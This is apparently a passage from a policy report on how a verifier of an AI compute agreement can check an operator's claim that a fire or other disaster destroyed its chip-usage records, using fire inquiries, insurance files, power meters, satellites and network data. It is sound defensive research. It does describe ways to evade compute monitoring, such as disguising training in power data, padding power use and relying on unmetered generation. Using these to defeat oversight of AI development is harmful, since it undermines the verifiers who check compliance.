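Investigators usually classify a fire as accidental, natural, deliberate or undetermined. Failing to find an accidental cause does not prove arson, because the fire may have destroyed the faulty part. Even a good investigation may not find the underlying cause. After a French fire involving lithium-ion batteries, BEA-RI examined the battery modules and their operating data and favored a failure of electrical insulation in the racks, but never learned why the insulation had failed. BEA-RI's *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie survenu le 6 avril 2023*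 lists a fault inside a battery cell as the most probable cause and contamination by moisture or dust as less probable but possible.

Small fires can be quicker to investigate. A fire burned out a 200-square-meter playroom at a nursery school in Le Havre on a Saturday evening in December 2025. An expert examined it the following Monday, and prosecutors then indicated that nobody else appeared to have been involved, according to Paris Normandie's *Incendie dans une école au Havre* (2025). If a verifier sets the same deadline for finding the cause of every fire, it will be too long for a fire like this or too short for one like Strasbourg.

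Several bodies may investigate the same fire, with different aims and powers. Firefighters see the scene first. In Strasbourg, they noted electrical arcs in the power room on arrival and took thermal images. Accident investigators such as BEA-RI try to prevent the next fire and don't assign blame. Police and prosecutors look for crimes, experts appointed by civil courts look for liability, and insurers send their own investigators.

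These inquiries don't automatically share their findings. The Strasbourg court had appointed a panel of experts, but BEA-RI saw neither their evidence nor their conclusions. BEA-RI's investigators also had no power under French law to take equipment for testing until August 2021, five months after the fire. An oversight agreement should therefore give the verifier access to the findings of every official inquiry and the right to have its own expert present when the suspect equipment is dismantled. This is especially important if the operator is a government, because the police and the fire service then work for the party under suspicion.

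### Strasbourg and the usual signs of arson

The Strasbourg fire had several features that people commonly take as signs of arson. It began almost simultaneously in two rooms, in the same week that OVHcloud announced plans for a share listing. Technicians had worked on the equipment shortly before, some of the operating data did not exist, and the company later stopped discussing the cause.

Two points of origin would be suspicious if nothing connected them. Here, the batteries in one room were wired to the UPS unit in the other, so one electrical fault could have started both fires. An inspector would need a wiring diagram to see this connection, because a floor plan would not show it.

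The timing is weak evidence. A company about to sell shares has good reason to avoid a fire, and according to DCD, OVHcloud estimated in its listing documents that this one would cost €105 million. Also, if a company has ten newsworthy weeks a year, about one accidental fire in five will fall in one of them. A fire in the week before a scheduled inspection would deserve more attention, because with four inspections a year, only about 8% of accidental fires would fall in those weeks.

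The recent maintenance makes a fault seem more likely than a crime. The UPS unit had repeatedly switched into a mode that bypasses its batteries, for no known reason, and technicians had been working on it in the days before the fire. Their reports recorded nothing unusual. The possible causes BEA-RI lists include an error during this work, moisture from the nearby cooling system, and operation outside the normal range.

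Identifying the unit takes care because the accounts differ. BEA-RI calls it UPS 2. DCD's *OVH fire Octave Klaba says UPS systems were ablaze* describes a video in which OVHcloud's founder said that thermal images showed fires in UPS 7 and UPS 8, and that UPS 7 had received maintenance the day before. The two accounts may number the same equipment differently, or the fire may have spread by the time firefighters took the images. An inventory of power equipment with serial numbers would have answered the question.

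Press reports made the evidence for moisture sound firmer than it was. DCD (2022) wrote that investigators had revealed that water was present in the power room minutes before the fire. A sensor behind the UPS had recorded an odd humidity reading at about 23:15 and a further rise just after 00:30, but BEA-RI could not tell whether these were real or measurement errors. DCD also reported that the lead-acid batteries had not contributed to the fire, although BEA-RI places one of the fire's two starting points on them. A verifier should read the original investigation before relying on an account of it.

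OVHcloud's silence also has an ordinary explanation. The company promised to publish its findings, then said it had to wait for the official reports, and still published nothing in 2022 after they appeared. By then more than 130 customers had joined a legal claim against it, and lawyers usually advise a company in that position to say little. An agreement could reduce this problem by letting an operator give its findings to the verifier in confidence and barring their use in civil suits.

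BEA-RI declined to name a cause in May 2022 because the court's experts had not finished their work, which included tests on similar equipment. In January 2023 the Tribunal de commerce de Lille Métropole noted that the inquiry was still open and the exact causes unknown. More than five years after the fire, no later judicial finding on the cause appears to be public, and nothing published points to arson.

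The same court rejected the claim that OVHcloud had been grossly negligent about fire safety, because nobody had shown that the company's technical choices caused the fire. It still held OVHcloud responsible for the lost backups. A verifier can likewise reach a conclusion about missing copies without knowing what caused the fire.

### Daejeon, from rumor to audit

Rumors of a cover-up began within two days of the Daejeon fire. On 28 September 2025 Lee Eonju, a senior member of the governing Democratic Party, listed several of them on social media to reject them, as The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Eonju* reports. One was that North Korea had started the fire to hide a cyberattack, and another was that the government had set it to hide unfavorable information. Lee had a political interest in denying this, and nobody outside the investigation could have known the cause then.

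The early accounts were confused enough to feed suspicion. According to Batteries News, the ministry and the data center said 13 people had been working at the site, while police had questioned seven and called the accounts inconsistent. No camera directly recorded the explosion. Workers and officials said the sparks came about 40 minutes after the power was cut, which would have made an accident during the work harder to explain.

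Police checked these statements against physical evidence. Of the 384 batteries, they picked out six that showed signs of sparking and planned to send them to the national forensic laboratory. They also sent the laboratory tools from the site, and used camera footage and work orders to establish who had been there. The six batteries came from the fifth-floor server room, which makes it very unlikely that the fire started in the basement.

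The Board of Audit and Inspection published its findings in September 2026. The contractors had illegally subcontracted the job down a chain that ended with two companies not registered for electrical work. Those companies dismantled the battery racks without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cable ends. The auditors presumed that sparks between racks 4 and 5 had started the fire. So the earlier statement about the power was probably wrong or incomplete, perhaps because someone had switched off one supply while the racks stayed live.

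"Presumed" leaves some doubt, and the auditors and the data center belong to the same state. But the auditors' account fits the damaged batteries and the work under way at the time, and it embarrasses the government. The center failed to notice that one of its two contractors sent nobody to ten progress meetings, and it didn't check who employed the outside workers even after the site manager announced that they were coming. A cover-up would more likely have blamed the batteries' manufacturer. No published evidence now supports the rumor that someone set the fire to hide information.

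The center had also kept fire inspectors out of its server rooms. According to The Korea Times, the National Fire Agency decided five months before the fire to inspect the site, but an official refused because the server rooms were a security zone. The Asia Business Daily's *National Information Resources Daejeon Center Unable to Conduct Fire Safety Inspection* describes a 2024 inspection limited to the first-floor common area. These may be separate refusals or one event reported with conflicting dates.

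After a fire, such a refusal looks like preparation for it. The refusal does have an innocent explanation, because the rules required the manager's consent for entry. But Daejeon's parent agency let inspectors see every floor of its centers in Gwangju, Daegu and Gongju. Security concerns therefore did not rule out inspection, and Daejeon's managers chose to refuse it. Operators of AI data centers will raise the same objection. An agreement could answer it in advance with a list of cleared inspectors, covered screens and a ban on phones and cameras other than the site's own. If a site still refused entry, the agreement could treat that as a breach right away, before any fire.

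### Fires suspected of destroying records

People often cite two fires outside the computer industry as possible attempts to destroy records. In May 1996, a fire badly damaged the Paris headquarters of Crédit Lyonnais, a state-owned French bank that had needed a huge government bailout and faced inquiries into its losses. In February 2014, a fire destroyed a Buenos Aires warehouse of Iron Mountain, a company that stores other firms' documents, and killed ten emergency workers. People suspected arson in both cases, largely because of whose papers were in the buildings.

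No court is known to have found that anyone set either fire to destroy records. Such a finding would need evidence that someone started the fire and separate evidence of their motive. A dismissed employee or an insurance fraudster can burn down an archive without caring what is in it, and an electrical fault can start a fire at a bank that is under investigation.

Motive is also easy to find afterwards. A large archive holds papers from hundreds of companies, and a cloud company's data center can have thousands of customers, so at any time some of them will be in a lawsuit or under investigation. A motive is more informative when the damage fits it, for example if the fire began beside the one set of records that inspectors had just requested, or if someone moved those records into the burned room shortly before. Investigators can check both facts against the storage layout and the custody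 log, even if they never determine the cause of the fire.

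## Insurance claims as evidence

After a serious fire, an operator with property insurance will normally file a claim for the damage. The insurer then counts the equipment, looks for the cause and checks whether the operator is telling the truth, because it would lose money by paying for servers that never existed. A verifier who can read the claim file therefore gets a second examination of the site, by someone with a reason to doubt the operator. But insurers have no reason to ask what the chips had computed, and the largest AI sites may have little outside insurance for their chips.

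### A claim from first notice to lawsuit

In the earlier example, an operator declared 10,000 H100s, of which inspectors found 2,650 burned, 1,100 damaged and 50 missing. At roughly $31,000 per chip, the burned ones cost about $83 million and the missing ones about $1.6 million.

An insurance claim begins with a notice of loss, in which the operator tells the insurer when and where the damage happened. Policies usually require this notice promptly. A verifier can compare it with the notice the operator sent under the oversight agreement. If the operator reported one burned hall to its insurer and two to the verifier on the same day, it should explain the difference.

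The insurer then sends a loss adjuster, who examines the damage and estimates what the policy should pay. The adjuster's first report normally includes dated photographs and a description of each damaged area. If the adjuster arrives before the cleaners, these photographs may be the best record of where the racks stood. Later reports may cover tests on the surviving equipment, which would show a verifier which servers still worked. According to the insurer Allianz Commercial (2026), restoration after a fire requires carefully assessing whether damaged systems can be safely repaired.

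For a large loss, the insurer usually also commissions a cause-and-origin report from a fire investigator. The insurer mainly wants to know whether the policyholder set the fire, which would normally void the cover, and whether it can recover its money from someone else. It has less reason to investigate other questions. For example, a policy usually still pays if an outsider or a junior employee set the fire, so the insurer may not look into that person's motive.

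The equipment schedule is probably the most useful document for a verifier. It lists the damaged items, ideally with their models, serial numbers, purchase dates and prices, and the adjuster checks it against invoices. The operator in the example would gain $1.6 million by listing the 50 missing chips as burned, so the insurer has good reason to ask for proof that they were in the building. The verifier can also keep the serial numbers and check later usage records for them, because a burned chip should not sign any new records.

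If an operator tells the verifier that a storage rack burned but leaves it off the insurance claim's schedule of losses, the rack may have survived. It may also have been rented, or have belonged to a customer with separate insurance.

An adjuster who checks the most expensive items first might never look at the drives that hold the usage records. At two terabytes a day, three months of records would fit on nine 20-terabyte drives. At an assumed $400 each, those drives would account for only $3,600 of an $83 million claim. A verifier should therefore ask for a separate list of drives.

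The policyholder then files a proof of loss, a formal and often sworn statement of what the disaster destroyed and what it was worth. Lying in it is a crime in most countries and usually lets the insurer reject the whole claim. An operator that falsely reported that a server hall had burned would therefore have to either commit insurance fraud as well or explain why it never filed a claim.

A business-interruption claim covers the income the operator lost while the site was out of action. Accountants estimate it from revenue before the fire, so the file may contain figures for the same months as the missing usage records. Suppose the operator told the verifier that 2,000 of its 10,000 chips were idle in April. At $2 per chip-hour, the other 8,000 could have earned at most $11.5 million that month. If the claim lists April revenue of $14 million, either some of the chips reported idle were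 working or the price was higher than $2. This check doesn't work for a company that trains only its own models, because it has no rental income.

Business-interruption claims can also take a long time to settle. *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims Difficulty* (2026), a guide by the law firm Bracewell, suggests that these claims may cause more disputes than any other part of a data center's insurance. Traditional policies assume that a business earns its income at one location, but an outage at one data center can affect services and customers elsewhere. A verifier can use the past revenue figures in the claim file before the insurer and policyholder agree on the lost income.

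When an insurer pays a claim, the settlement agreement shows how much of the claim it accepted. The agreement may give only a single sum and leave disputed items unresolved. After paying for equipment in full, the insurer may also take the wreckage and sell it. A verifier needs to know before that happens, because the wreckage could include readable drives or working chips.

Finally, the insurer can usually sue whoever was at fault, such as a battery manufacturer, in the policyholder's place, which is called subrogation. The manufacturer would have a strong incentive to argue that the operator caused the fire, so the court file may contain a more hostile examination of the operator's account than the original claim did. But such a suit can take years, and some contracts rule it out.

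### What insurers have no reason to check

An insurer checks what affects the payment. A ruined drive costs the same to replace whether it held three months of usage records or nothing, and whether or not a copy exists in another city. Some policies pay to restore lost data, and a claim under one of these would have to describe the data. But usage records earn the operator nothing, so an honest operator might not bother to claim for them.

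An insurance claim that matches what the operator told the verifier is weak evidence by itself, because a dishonest operator could exaggerate its losses to get a larger payout from the insurer and to have the verifier excuse more missing records. The verifier should give weight to what the insurer's adjuster confirmed independently, such as the serial number on a burned server, rather than to the operator's own list of losses.

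An operator can exaggerate the value of its lost equipment in an insurance claim while telling the truth about what was destroyed. It might describe four-year-old servers as new to get a larger payment, even though the fire did destroy them and the records on them. A verifier who discovered this would have reason to distrust the operator's other statements, but not proof that it had deleted anything.

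An insurer may also pay without knowing what caused a fire, so payment shows only that it found no sufficient reason to refuse. Property policies generally cover accidental fires whatever started them, and a long investigation may cost more than the insurer could recover from anyone.

### Strasbourg: €105 million in costs and €58 million from insurers

DCD (2021), drawing largely on a summary in the magazine *L'Usine Nouvelle*, broke down the possible €105 million cost that OVHcloud gave in its listing documents. A source at OVHcloud told DCD that the company had spent only €61 million so far and that insurance had covered €58 million of that.

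| Item | Amount (€ million) | What it shows about destroyed equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | 2.9 | Nothing directly |
| Credits for services not delivered | 5.2 | Nothing directly, since undamaged servers were also off |
| Vouchers for customers | 28.3, of which customers had used 20.5 | Nothing |
| Scrapped servers | 15.8 | Value of the servers, without a count |
| New servers | 18.4 | Cost of replacements, without a count |
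| Exceptional charges | 39.2, including 32.3 for experts, procedures and possible liability | Very little |

These items add up to €109.8 million if all the vouchers are counted, or €102 million if only the used ones are, so the press summary doesn't show how OVHcloud reached its total. Even so, scrapped servers made up only about 15% of the €105 million. A verifier who took the full amount as a measure of destroyed hardware would overestimate the damage several times over.

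DCD wrote that OVHcloud had to "spend" €15.8 million scrapping the servers. For the 14,046 servers in SBG2, that would be about €1,125 each, which seems far too much for disposal. The amount is more plausibly the used servers' remaining value in the company's accounts. But 10,000 servers worth €1,580 each would give the same total, so the amount can't confirm the number of servers. To confirm that number, a verifier would need the equipment schedule, which OVHcloud has not published.

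The company's annual results, OVHcloud (2021), broadly agree with the filing. They report a €28 million effect on revenue from the fire, close to the filing's €28.6 million total for lost revenue, credits and used vouchers. Provisions for payments due within a year rose from €21,000 to €31.4 million, about the amount set aside for experts and liability. This consistency is mildly reassuring, but both sets of figures came from OVHcloud's own books.

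Published accounts can also hide the size of a loss. The same results show a net charge of €9.5 million for unusual income and expenses, less than a quarter of the fire's exceptional charges. The insurance payment probably accounts for most of the difference. A verifier who saw only the net figure could conclude that the fire had been minor.

In the following half-year, OVHcloud recorded another €3 million in accelerated depreciation for damaged servers, according to DCD's *OVHcloud reports 14 percent growth but last year's fire caused a loss* (2022). This means the company reduced the servers' value in its accounts faster than it had planned. It may have hoped at first to keep using them, in which case an early list of destroyed equipment would have left them out.

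A verifier in September 2021 could have inferred from the insurance payment that the fire was real, that it had destroyed a lot of property and that the insurers had found no reason to withhold the money. The payment would not have shown how the fire began, because the insurers had covered €58 million of the cost months before BEA-RI reported that it could not establish a cause. It also would not have shown which customers had copies elsewhere.

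The insurers' later behavior also suggests that they didn't suspect fraud. According to OVHcloud's *Document d'enregistrement universel 2025* (2025), the company had great difficulty renewing its French property insurance in September 2021, and the insurers imposed many conditions. They lifted those conditions as OVHcloud carried out a fire-prevention plan, and its premium for 2026 was about 59% lower than for 2025. Insurers who thought OVHcloud had burned its own building would probably not have been satisfied with better fire protection.

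The 2025 document also describes records that would exist before any disaster. Engineers from OVHcloud's broker and insurers inspect most of its industrial sites every year, and an outside firm values the equipment and buildings at the most important ones. The policy planned for January 2026 covers up to €500 million per claim, which the company describes as its maximum possible loss. Such estimates normally consider how far a fire could spread before walls or firefighters stopped it. If an operator later reported damage far beyond its insurers' worst-case estimate, a verifier should ask it to explain the difference.

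### Daejeon: three estimates of one fire

After the fire in Daejeon, the data center estimated its loss at 59.7 billion won (about $44 million) by market value and 107 billion won by replacement cost. The Korean Association for Public Administration, in a study for the Board of Audit and Inspection, estimated 351.1 billion won, Financial News reports. The auditors accused the center of underestimating the damage, according to The Korea Times.

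Much of the difference comes from what each figure measures. Market value is what the used equipment was worth just before the fire, while replacement cost is the price of buying new equipment. A five-year-old server might have lost most of its value and still cost the full price to replace. The center's market value is 56% of its replacement cost, which is unsurprising for a building full of used equipment. If the center had quoted only replacement cost, the study's total would have been 3.3 times the center's figure instead of 5.9 times.

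The study also included social costs, which are generally losses to people outside the organization, such as the time citizens waste when they can't use a public service. The center's figures covered damage to the building and facilities, and costs such as removing debris. Public services were disrupted for up to 95 days, so social costs could easily exceed the value of the burned equipment. Neither newspaper gives a breakdown of the study, so it is unclear whether the researchers also found damaged equipment that the center had missed.

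A verifier should therefore compare replacement costs for the same list of equipment, leaving out social costs, before drawing conclusions from a gap between the estimates. If one side's list then contained 300 more servers than the other's, the verifier could investigate that difference. None of the three published figures gives a separate value for the 858 terabytes of lost documents, so the verifier would learn nothing about the lost data even if all three agreed.

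The center may not have had a complete list of what it was running. Early reports put the number of stopped systems at 647, but *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a February plan by South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), puts it at 709. An insurer or verifier who accepted the first list would have missed 62 systems, about 9% of the total.

### When no useful claim will exist

The AI sites that most interest a verifier may be the least likely to produce a useful insurance claim, because the largest campuses are hard to insure in full. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* estimates that the value to insure at some of them will reach $20 billion to $30 billion, while even large insurers that have raised their limits offer only a few billion dollars per site. Brokers quoted in Snape's *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data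 centers* say that $10 billion of cover for one site requires 40 or more insurers. ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured* estimates that a third to a half of project value falls outside traditional insurance.

S&P expects operators to insure computing equipment and business interruption only partly, or to carry those risks themselves. After a fire at a large AI campus, an outside insurer might therefore examine the walls, transformers and batteries closely but have no reason to count the chips. S&P gives no figure for the share of installed AI chips with outside cover. Companies that borrowed to buy their chips may have more outside cover because, as Snape notes, lenders want protection for the full value.

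Large cloud companies often use a captive insurer, an insurer owned by the business it insures. A claim on a captive can produce all the usual documents, but the captive has no independent reason to challenge them, since the money stays within the group. The documents are more useful if the captive has bought reinsurance (insurance for insurers) from an outside company, which would want its own proof before paying.

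A high deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, has a similar effect. If the deductible is $5 million, an accident that destroys 150 H100s leads to no payment and probably no claim. A burst pipe in a storage room could ruin every usage record at the site while causing far less than $5 million in damage. So insurance evidence will often be missing for the small accidents that are easiest to invent.

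Governments often carry the risk of damage to their own buildings, so there may be no insurer. A state auditor can partly fill an insurer's role, as in Daejeon, where the auditors publicly contradicted the center. But an auditor may not be willing or able to do that for a secret military site.

War exclusions could leave operators without payment after attacks such as those on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. A disputed claim could still be informative, because to be paid, the operator would have to argue that the damage was not an act of war. If it told its insurer that an electrical fault had destroyed a hall but told the verifier that a drone had, at least one of the statements would be false.

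Any insurance may be spread over several policies. Allianz Commercial warns that a single event can lead to claims under property, construction, business-interruption, liability and cyber policies. Oehninger and Nemeroff explain in *Key Insurance Coverage Considerations for AI Data Centers* that a separate builder's risk policy may cover a campus's buildings and equipment during construction. A verifier should ask for every claim from the event, because the property file might list the burned drives while a cyber or liability file might describe the data on them.

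### Consent to disclosure

Insurance files are normally confidential. DCD's *OVHcloud revenues are up* reports that OVHcloud cited the involvement of insurers as one reason for withholding its findings on the Strasbourg fire. A verifier given this reason would have trouble telling whether the operator was unable or unwilling to share what it knew.

An oversight agreement should therefore require the operator, before any disaster, to authorize its insurers, brokers and adjusters to give the verifier the notice of loss, photographs, cause-and-origin report, equipment schedule, proof of loss, revenue figures and settlement. The authorization should also cover site inspections and valuations from before the disaster, and the policy itself. Without the policy, a verifier couldn't tell whether a missing claim was suspicious or the loss fell below the deductible.

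The operator's consent may not be enough to release all the reports, because the insurer commissioned some of them and may want to keep them secret for a lawsuit. The policy should also contain the insurer's consent, and where 40 insurers share the risk, it should bind all of them. It should require the insurer to warn the verifier before selling or destroying any wreckage, and to report whether it rejected the claim or the operator withdrew it. Any later settlement would need an exception to its confidentiality clause.

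In return, the verifier would have to keep the files confidential. The agreement could let the insurer remove customers' names and the price of the policy, which the verifier doesn't need. Legal advice could also stay private, as long as the verifier received the photographs, test results and serial numbers.

If disclosure were required only after an insurance claim, an operator with something to hide could avoid it by paying for the damage itself. The agreement should therefore require a signed equipment schedule whenever an operator says a disaster destroyed its records, whether or not it files an insurance claim. For sites without outside insurance, the agreement could also require the operator to pay for an independent adjuster chosen by the verifier. That adjuster would not have an insurer's money at stake, but could be told from the start to look for the drives.

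## Power, satellite, network and customer records

An insurer's file exists only if the operator makes a claim. The electricity company, the fire service, satellite agencies and customers collect other evidence of a disaster whatever the operator does. Most of it can help show that a disaster happened, and some of it shows when it began and how far it spread. Apart from electricity data, very little of it covers what the chips had been doing in the months before, which is the information the operator says it has lost.

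### Electricity meters

An electricity company normally measures consumption where its line enters a site. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters that take a reading every 15 minutes or every hour, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). The company stores the readings on its own computers, so a fire at the data center can destroy the meter but not the stored readings. Companies need the readings for bills and disputes and usually keep them for at least a year, but rules vary. A verifier should ask the company on the first day not to delete any readings.

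Power readings give only a rough time for a disaster, because they show when the power went off rather than when the disaster began. In Strasbourg, the grid company cut the mains power 75 minutes after the first alarm.

The same readings put an upper limit on how hard the chips could have worked in the months before a disaster. Parshall estimates that an H100 in heavy use draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server, and that cooling adds roughly 60%. Ten thousand H100s would therefore draw about 16 megawatts at the meter in heavy use, and an assumed 4 megawatts when idle.

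Suppose the operator says that a June fire destroyed its records for April, when all the chips were idle. If the site averaged 15 megawatts in April, that is false unless something else there was using the power. If it averaged 6 megawatts, the chips can have been busy for only a small part of the month:

share of time busy = (6 − 4) ÷ (16 − 4) ≈ 17%

At 40% utilization, that is about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, compared with 1.0 × 10^25 for a fully busy month. The verifier could rule out a training run at the EU's threshold but not one at the draft treaty's limit.

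### From megawatts to operations

The weakest step in this estimate is converting power to computation. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, and that it can't be determined from the chip's power draw. Less precise arithmetic also takes less energy per operation.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much work an operator could hide in this way on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. They assumed that the verifier has a perfect power meter, knows how much work the operator declared and can check the precision used. In the theoretical worst case, the verifier could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the chip could have done at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster, less precise format. The researchers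 also ran a disguised workload that hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

Their limit falls to 0.34 if the verifier can repeat the declared work on its own hardware and knows the clock speed the operator used. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use, and without one, repeating the work barely lowers the limit. With further assumptions about the hidden work, the limit falls to 0.059. A fire may also destroy the code and data needed to repeat the work, which could leave a verifier with the weaker limits.

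An operator that says its chips were idle could hide less computation, because it has no declared work to explain the electricity use. With the same measurements, the formula gives a limit of about 26% of peak capacity for idle chips, assuming they ran the operations that use the least energy. Those operations are multiplications of zeros, which would be useless for training. For the language-model computations measured, the limit is about 5%. If H100s behaved like A100s, 5% of the peak capacity of 10,000 chips over a month would be about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, enough for a run that the draft treaty would prohibit. The measurements come from single GPUs, and nobody has yet extended the formula to a whole data center.

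A verifier can improve on a general formula by using the site's own history. If the usage records for January to March survived elsewhere, the verifier can compare them with the meter readings for those months to learn how much power the cluster normally drew for a given amount of work. It can then use that ratio to estimate April's work from April's meter readings. The estimate would be unreliable if the operator had since changed its chips, cooling or type of work, or had falsified the earlier records.

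### What else can blur the readings

Many sites generate some of their own power, which the electricity company's meter doesn't measure. Parshall's analysis excludes off-grid generation. Baker and colleagues warn of hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and suggest checking power readings against a site's cooling equipment and heat output. Gas bills and fuel delivery records would also help. Without figures for on-site generation, a low meter reading is weak evidence that a site used little power.

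A high reading may also come from ordinary cloud servers on the same campus rather than from the AI chips. Parshall assumes that a hidden cluster would be noticeable unless the site around it used at least five times as much power. By that standard, the 16-megawatt cluster could go unnoticed on a campus that averages 80 megawatts. An operator could also run pointless calculations in permitted months so that its power consumption looks the same all year.

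Electricity companies have some experience catching customers who bypass the meter. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power leaving its substations with the total recorded by its customers' meters, which helped it find the thieves and cut the theft by more than 80%. A verifier could ask for the same comparison on the line that feeds a data center. If a government operates the data center and also owns the electricity company, neither set of readings is independent.

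### Faster meters

Power readings taken several times a second can show what kind of work the chips were doing. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and the site's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a method for detecting this rhythm in simulated data. With at least two readings a second, the method detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

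The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computation needed for training by 93% to 267%. Other equipment with a similar cycle can set off the detector, and nobody has yet tested the detector on a real data center.

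Billing data can't be analyzed this way afterwards because its 15-minute averages smooth out the rhythm. Someone has to install the faster meter before the disaster and store its data elsewhere. At two readings a second and eight bytes per reading, a year of data takes up about 500 megabytes, so it would be easy to send to the verifier. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying chip activity from measures such as power use is probably difficult when the operator is a well-resourced state, but could be feasible, especially if the verifier has temporary access to the code. Even an imperfect fast meter would make cheating harder.

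### Satellites

Some weather and environmental satellites detect fires by their heat. Those in low orbits pass over a given place at least twice a day and can locate a fire to within a few hundred meters. Satellites in fixed positions above the equator scan every 10 or 15 minutes, but each pixel is at least two kilometers across. Both kinds work best on large fires in the open. They may miss a battery fire that never breaks through the roof, or any fire under thick cloud.

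Satellite images can show the damage afterwards. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites usually photograph each place about every five days, and their sharpest images have pixels 10 meters across. A burned room of 200 square meters would fill two of those pixels. Commercial satellites can show details about 30 centimeters across, often within a day or two, if someone orders the image. Archives usually include earlier images of the site for comparison.

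The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf show how much satellite images can confirm. The satellite-analysis company SynMax published images with 3-meter pixels that showed a change to the roof of one site in the UAE, but noted that smaller damage might not be visible at that resolution. Iran's Revolutionary Guard later released detailed images of damage at two sites in Bahrain. Bloomberg News reviewed independent Sentinel-2 images, which showed damage at both sites but not its extent, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. Amazon eventually declared all data stored only in its Bahrain region lost, which images of the roofs could not have shown.

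An operator can't easily alter a foreign agency's archive of satellite images, but it can put a tarpaulin over an undamaged roof or finish repairs before the next clear day. Satellite images are therefore good for exposing an invented large fire but nearly useless for checking a claim of a burst pipe.

### Network measurements

Several companies and research groups continuously test which websites and networks can be reached. After the Strasbourg fire, the internet-monitoring company Netcraft found about 3.6 million websites offline across 464,000 domains, BTW Media reports. More than 18% of the internet addresses that Netcraft attributed to OVHcloud did not respond. These numbers show a large outage, but they include sites on undamaged servers that were switched off and later restarted. They also can't be compared directly with OVHcloud's 120,000 affected services, because one rented server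 can host many websites.

Network data can confirm the time and scale of an outage but still leave it uncertain which building was hit. In September 2026, Russian drones damaged data centers in Kyiv, and the monitoring group NetBlocks measured partial losses of connection at four internet providers. One of them, Utels, said that a data center with its core equipment had been damaged and that it had restored service to most customers within about two hours. Russia named two data centers that it claimed to have hit, but Antoniuk (2026), in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*, found no independent confirmation that those were the ones damaged.

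Network traffic data is poor evidence of what caused an outage. Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, compared a power cut in Tanzania in June 2026 with a shutdown that the country's government had ordered the previous October. The two looked nearly identical in traffic data from Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic. An operator that wanted to fake a disaster could produce the same pattern by unplugging its network cables.

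Traffic to Amazon's UAE region stayed low in the months after the Gulf strikes, as Ohlsen also found. This is consistent with the physical damage, but part of the drop may be due to customers moving elsewhere, which Cloudflare says Amazon had urged them to do. IT Brief Australia reports that connection failures rose gradually at first, over several days.

Network data is more useful for telling separate events apart. Cloudflare recorded another disruption in Bahrain on 23 March, three weeks after the first strikes. If an operator blamed the second event for its lost records, a verifier could ask which records had survived the first.

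### Customers and status pages

Cloud companies post their own accounts of outages on status pages, usually within hours. On 1 March 2026, Amazon wrote that "objects" had struck one of its UAE zones at around 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, creating sparks and fire, 404 Media reported. Customers were already reporting outages in that zone and another. By late the next day, Amazon was reporting damage at three sites, according to Fortune (2026). A verifier should save copies of these pages early, because the company can edit them.

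A tenant's incident page is better evidence, since the tenant doesn't work for the operator. Google had network equipment in the Delhi data center that burned in June 2026. Google Cloud's *Incident affecting Hybrid Connectivity, Media CDN, Virtual Private Cloud (VPC)* (2026) reports a fire at an unnamed third-party site and an emergency shutdown of Google's equipment there. It gives the incident's start as midnight Pacific time, or 12:30 p.m. in Delhi, although the fire broke out early that morning. The time may be rounded, or the disruption may have begun hours after the fire.

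On 22 June, Google wrote that its staff had been able to enter the damaged site after a safety clearance. If the Delhi operator had told a verifier that nobody could go in for the first two weeks, Google's update would have supported that claim. But Google had only networking equipment in the building, so its updates contain nothing about how many servers burned.

Customers also receive letters, such as the one Matrix Cellular got after the Delhi fire. In their Reuters report, Kalra and Vengattil also quote the data-center company's first assessment, that the damage was limited to one data hall and its associated infrastructure. A verifier could compare what an operator tells its customers with what it tells the verifier. An operator that had told customers their data in hall 5 was safe would have trouble claiming that the usage records there had burned.

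Customers of an AI cloud may also hold evidence of past chip use. A company that rented 2,000 chips in April should have invoices, and perhaps its own logs of the jobs it ran. These records could cover part of the missing period. They would not cover chips the operator used itself, and a customer could be a shell company that the operator controls. Some customers will have no records. Matrix, for example, told Reuters that the data it lost included its own usage records.

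### Emergency calls, exchange notices and hardware orders

A fire service records when a call came in, when crews arrived and usually what they found. In Strasbourg, the first crews arrived at 00:59 and the fire was out at 10:02. OVHcloud's public page put the outbreak at 00:47, five minutes after its staff had called for help, so the fire service's log is the better source for the time. Crews can also say which rooms they entered and where they saw flames. However, the fire service may have no record of a fire handled by a site's own fire team, and it won't have one of a failed storage rack.

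Listed companies often have to announce serious events quickly, and they can be penalized for false announcements. Tata Communications told the Indian exchanges about the Delhi fire on the day it happened. According to Kalra and Vengattil, the company said it had activated its business-continuity plans. A notice like this commits the company to a date and a first account of events, but it will rarely mention usage records because investors want to know about money and service.

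Orders for replacement hardware can help show whether an operator exaggerated its loss. Suppliers keep invoices and delivery notes for years for tax purposes, often with serial numbers. If an operator says that 2,650 H100s burned and then buys 400 accelerators, it may have lost fewer than it says, but it may also be buying newer, faster chips, waiting for stock or giving up the site. Orders from before the event are also worth checking. An operator that bought replacement drives a week before a fire in its storage room would need to explain why, although large data centers buy spare drives all the time.

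### Sites with no outside customers

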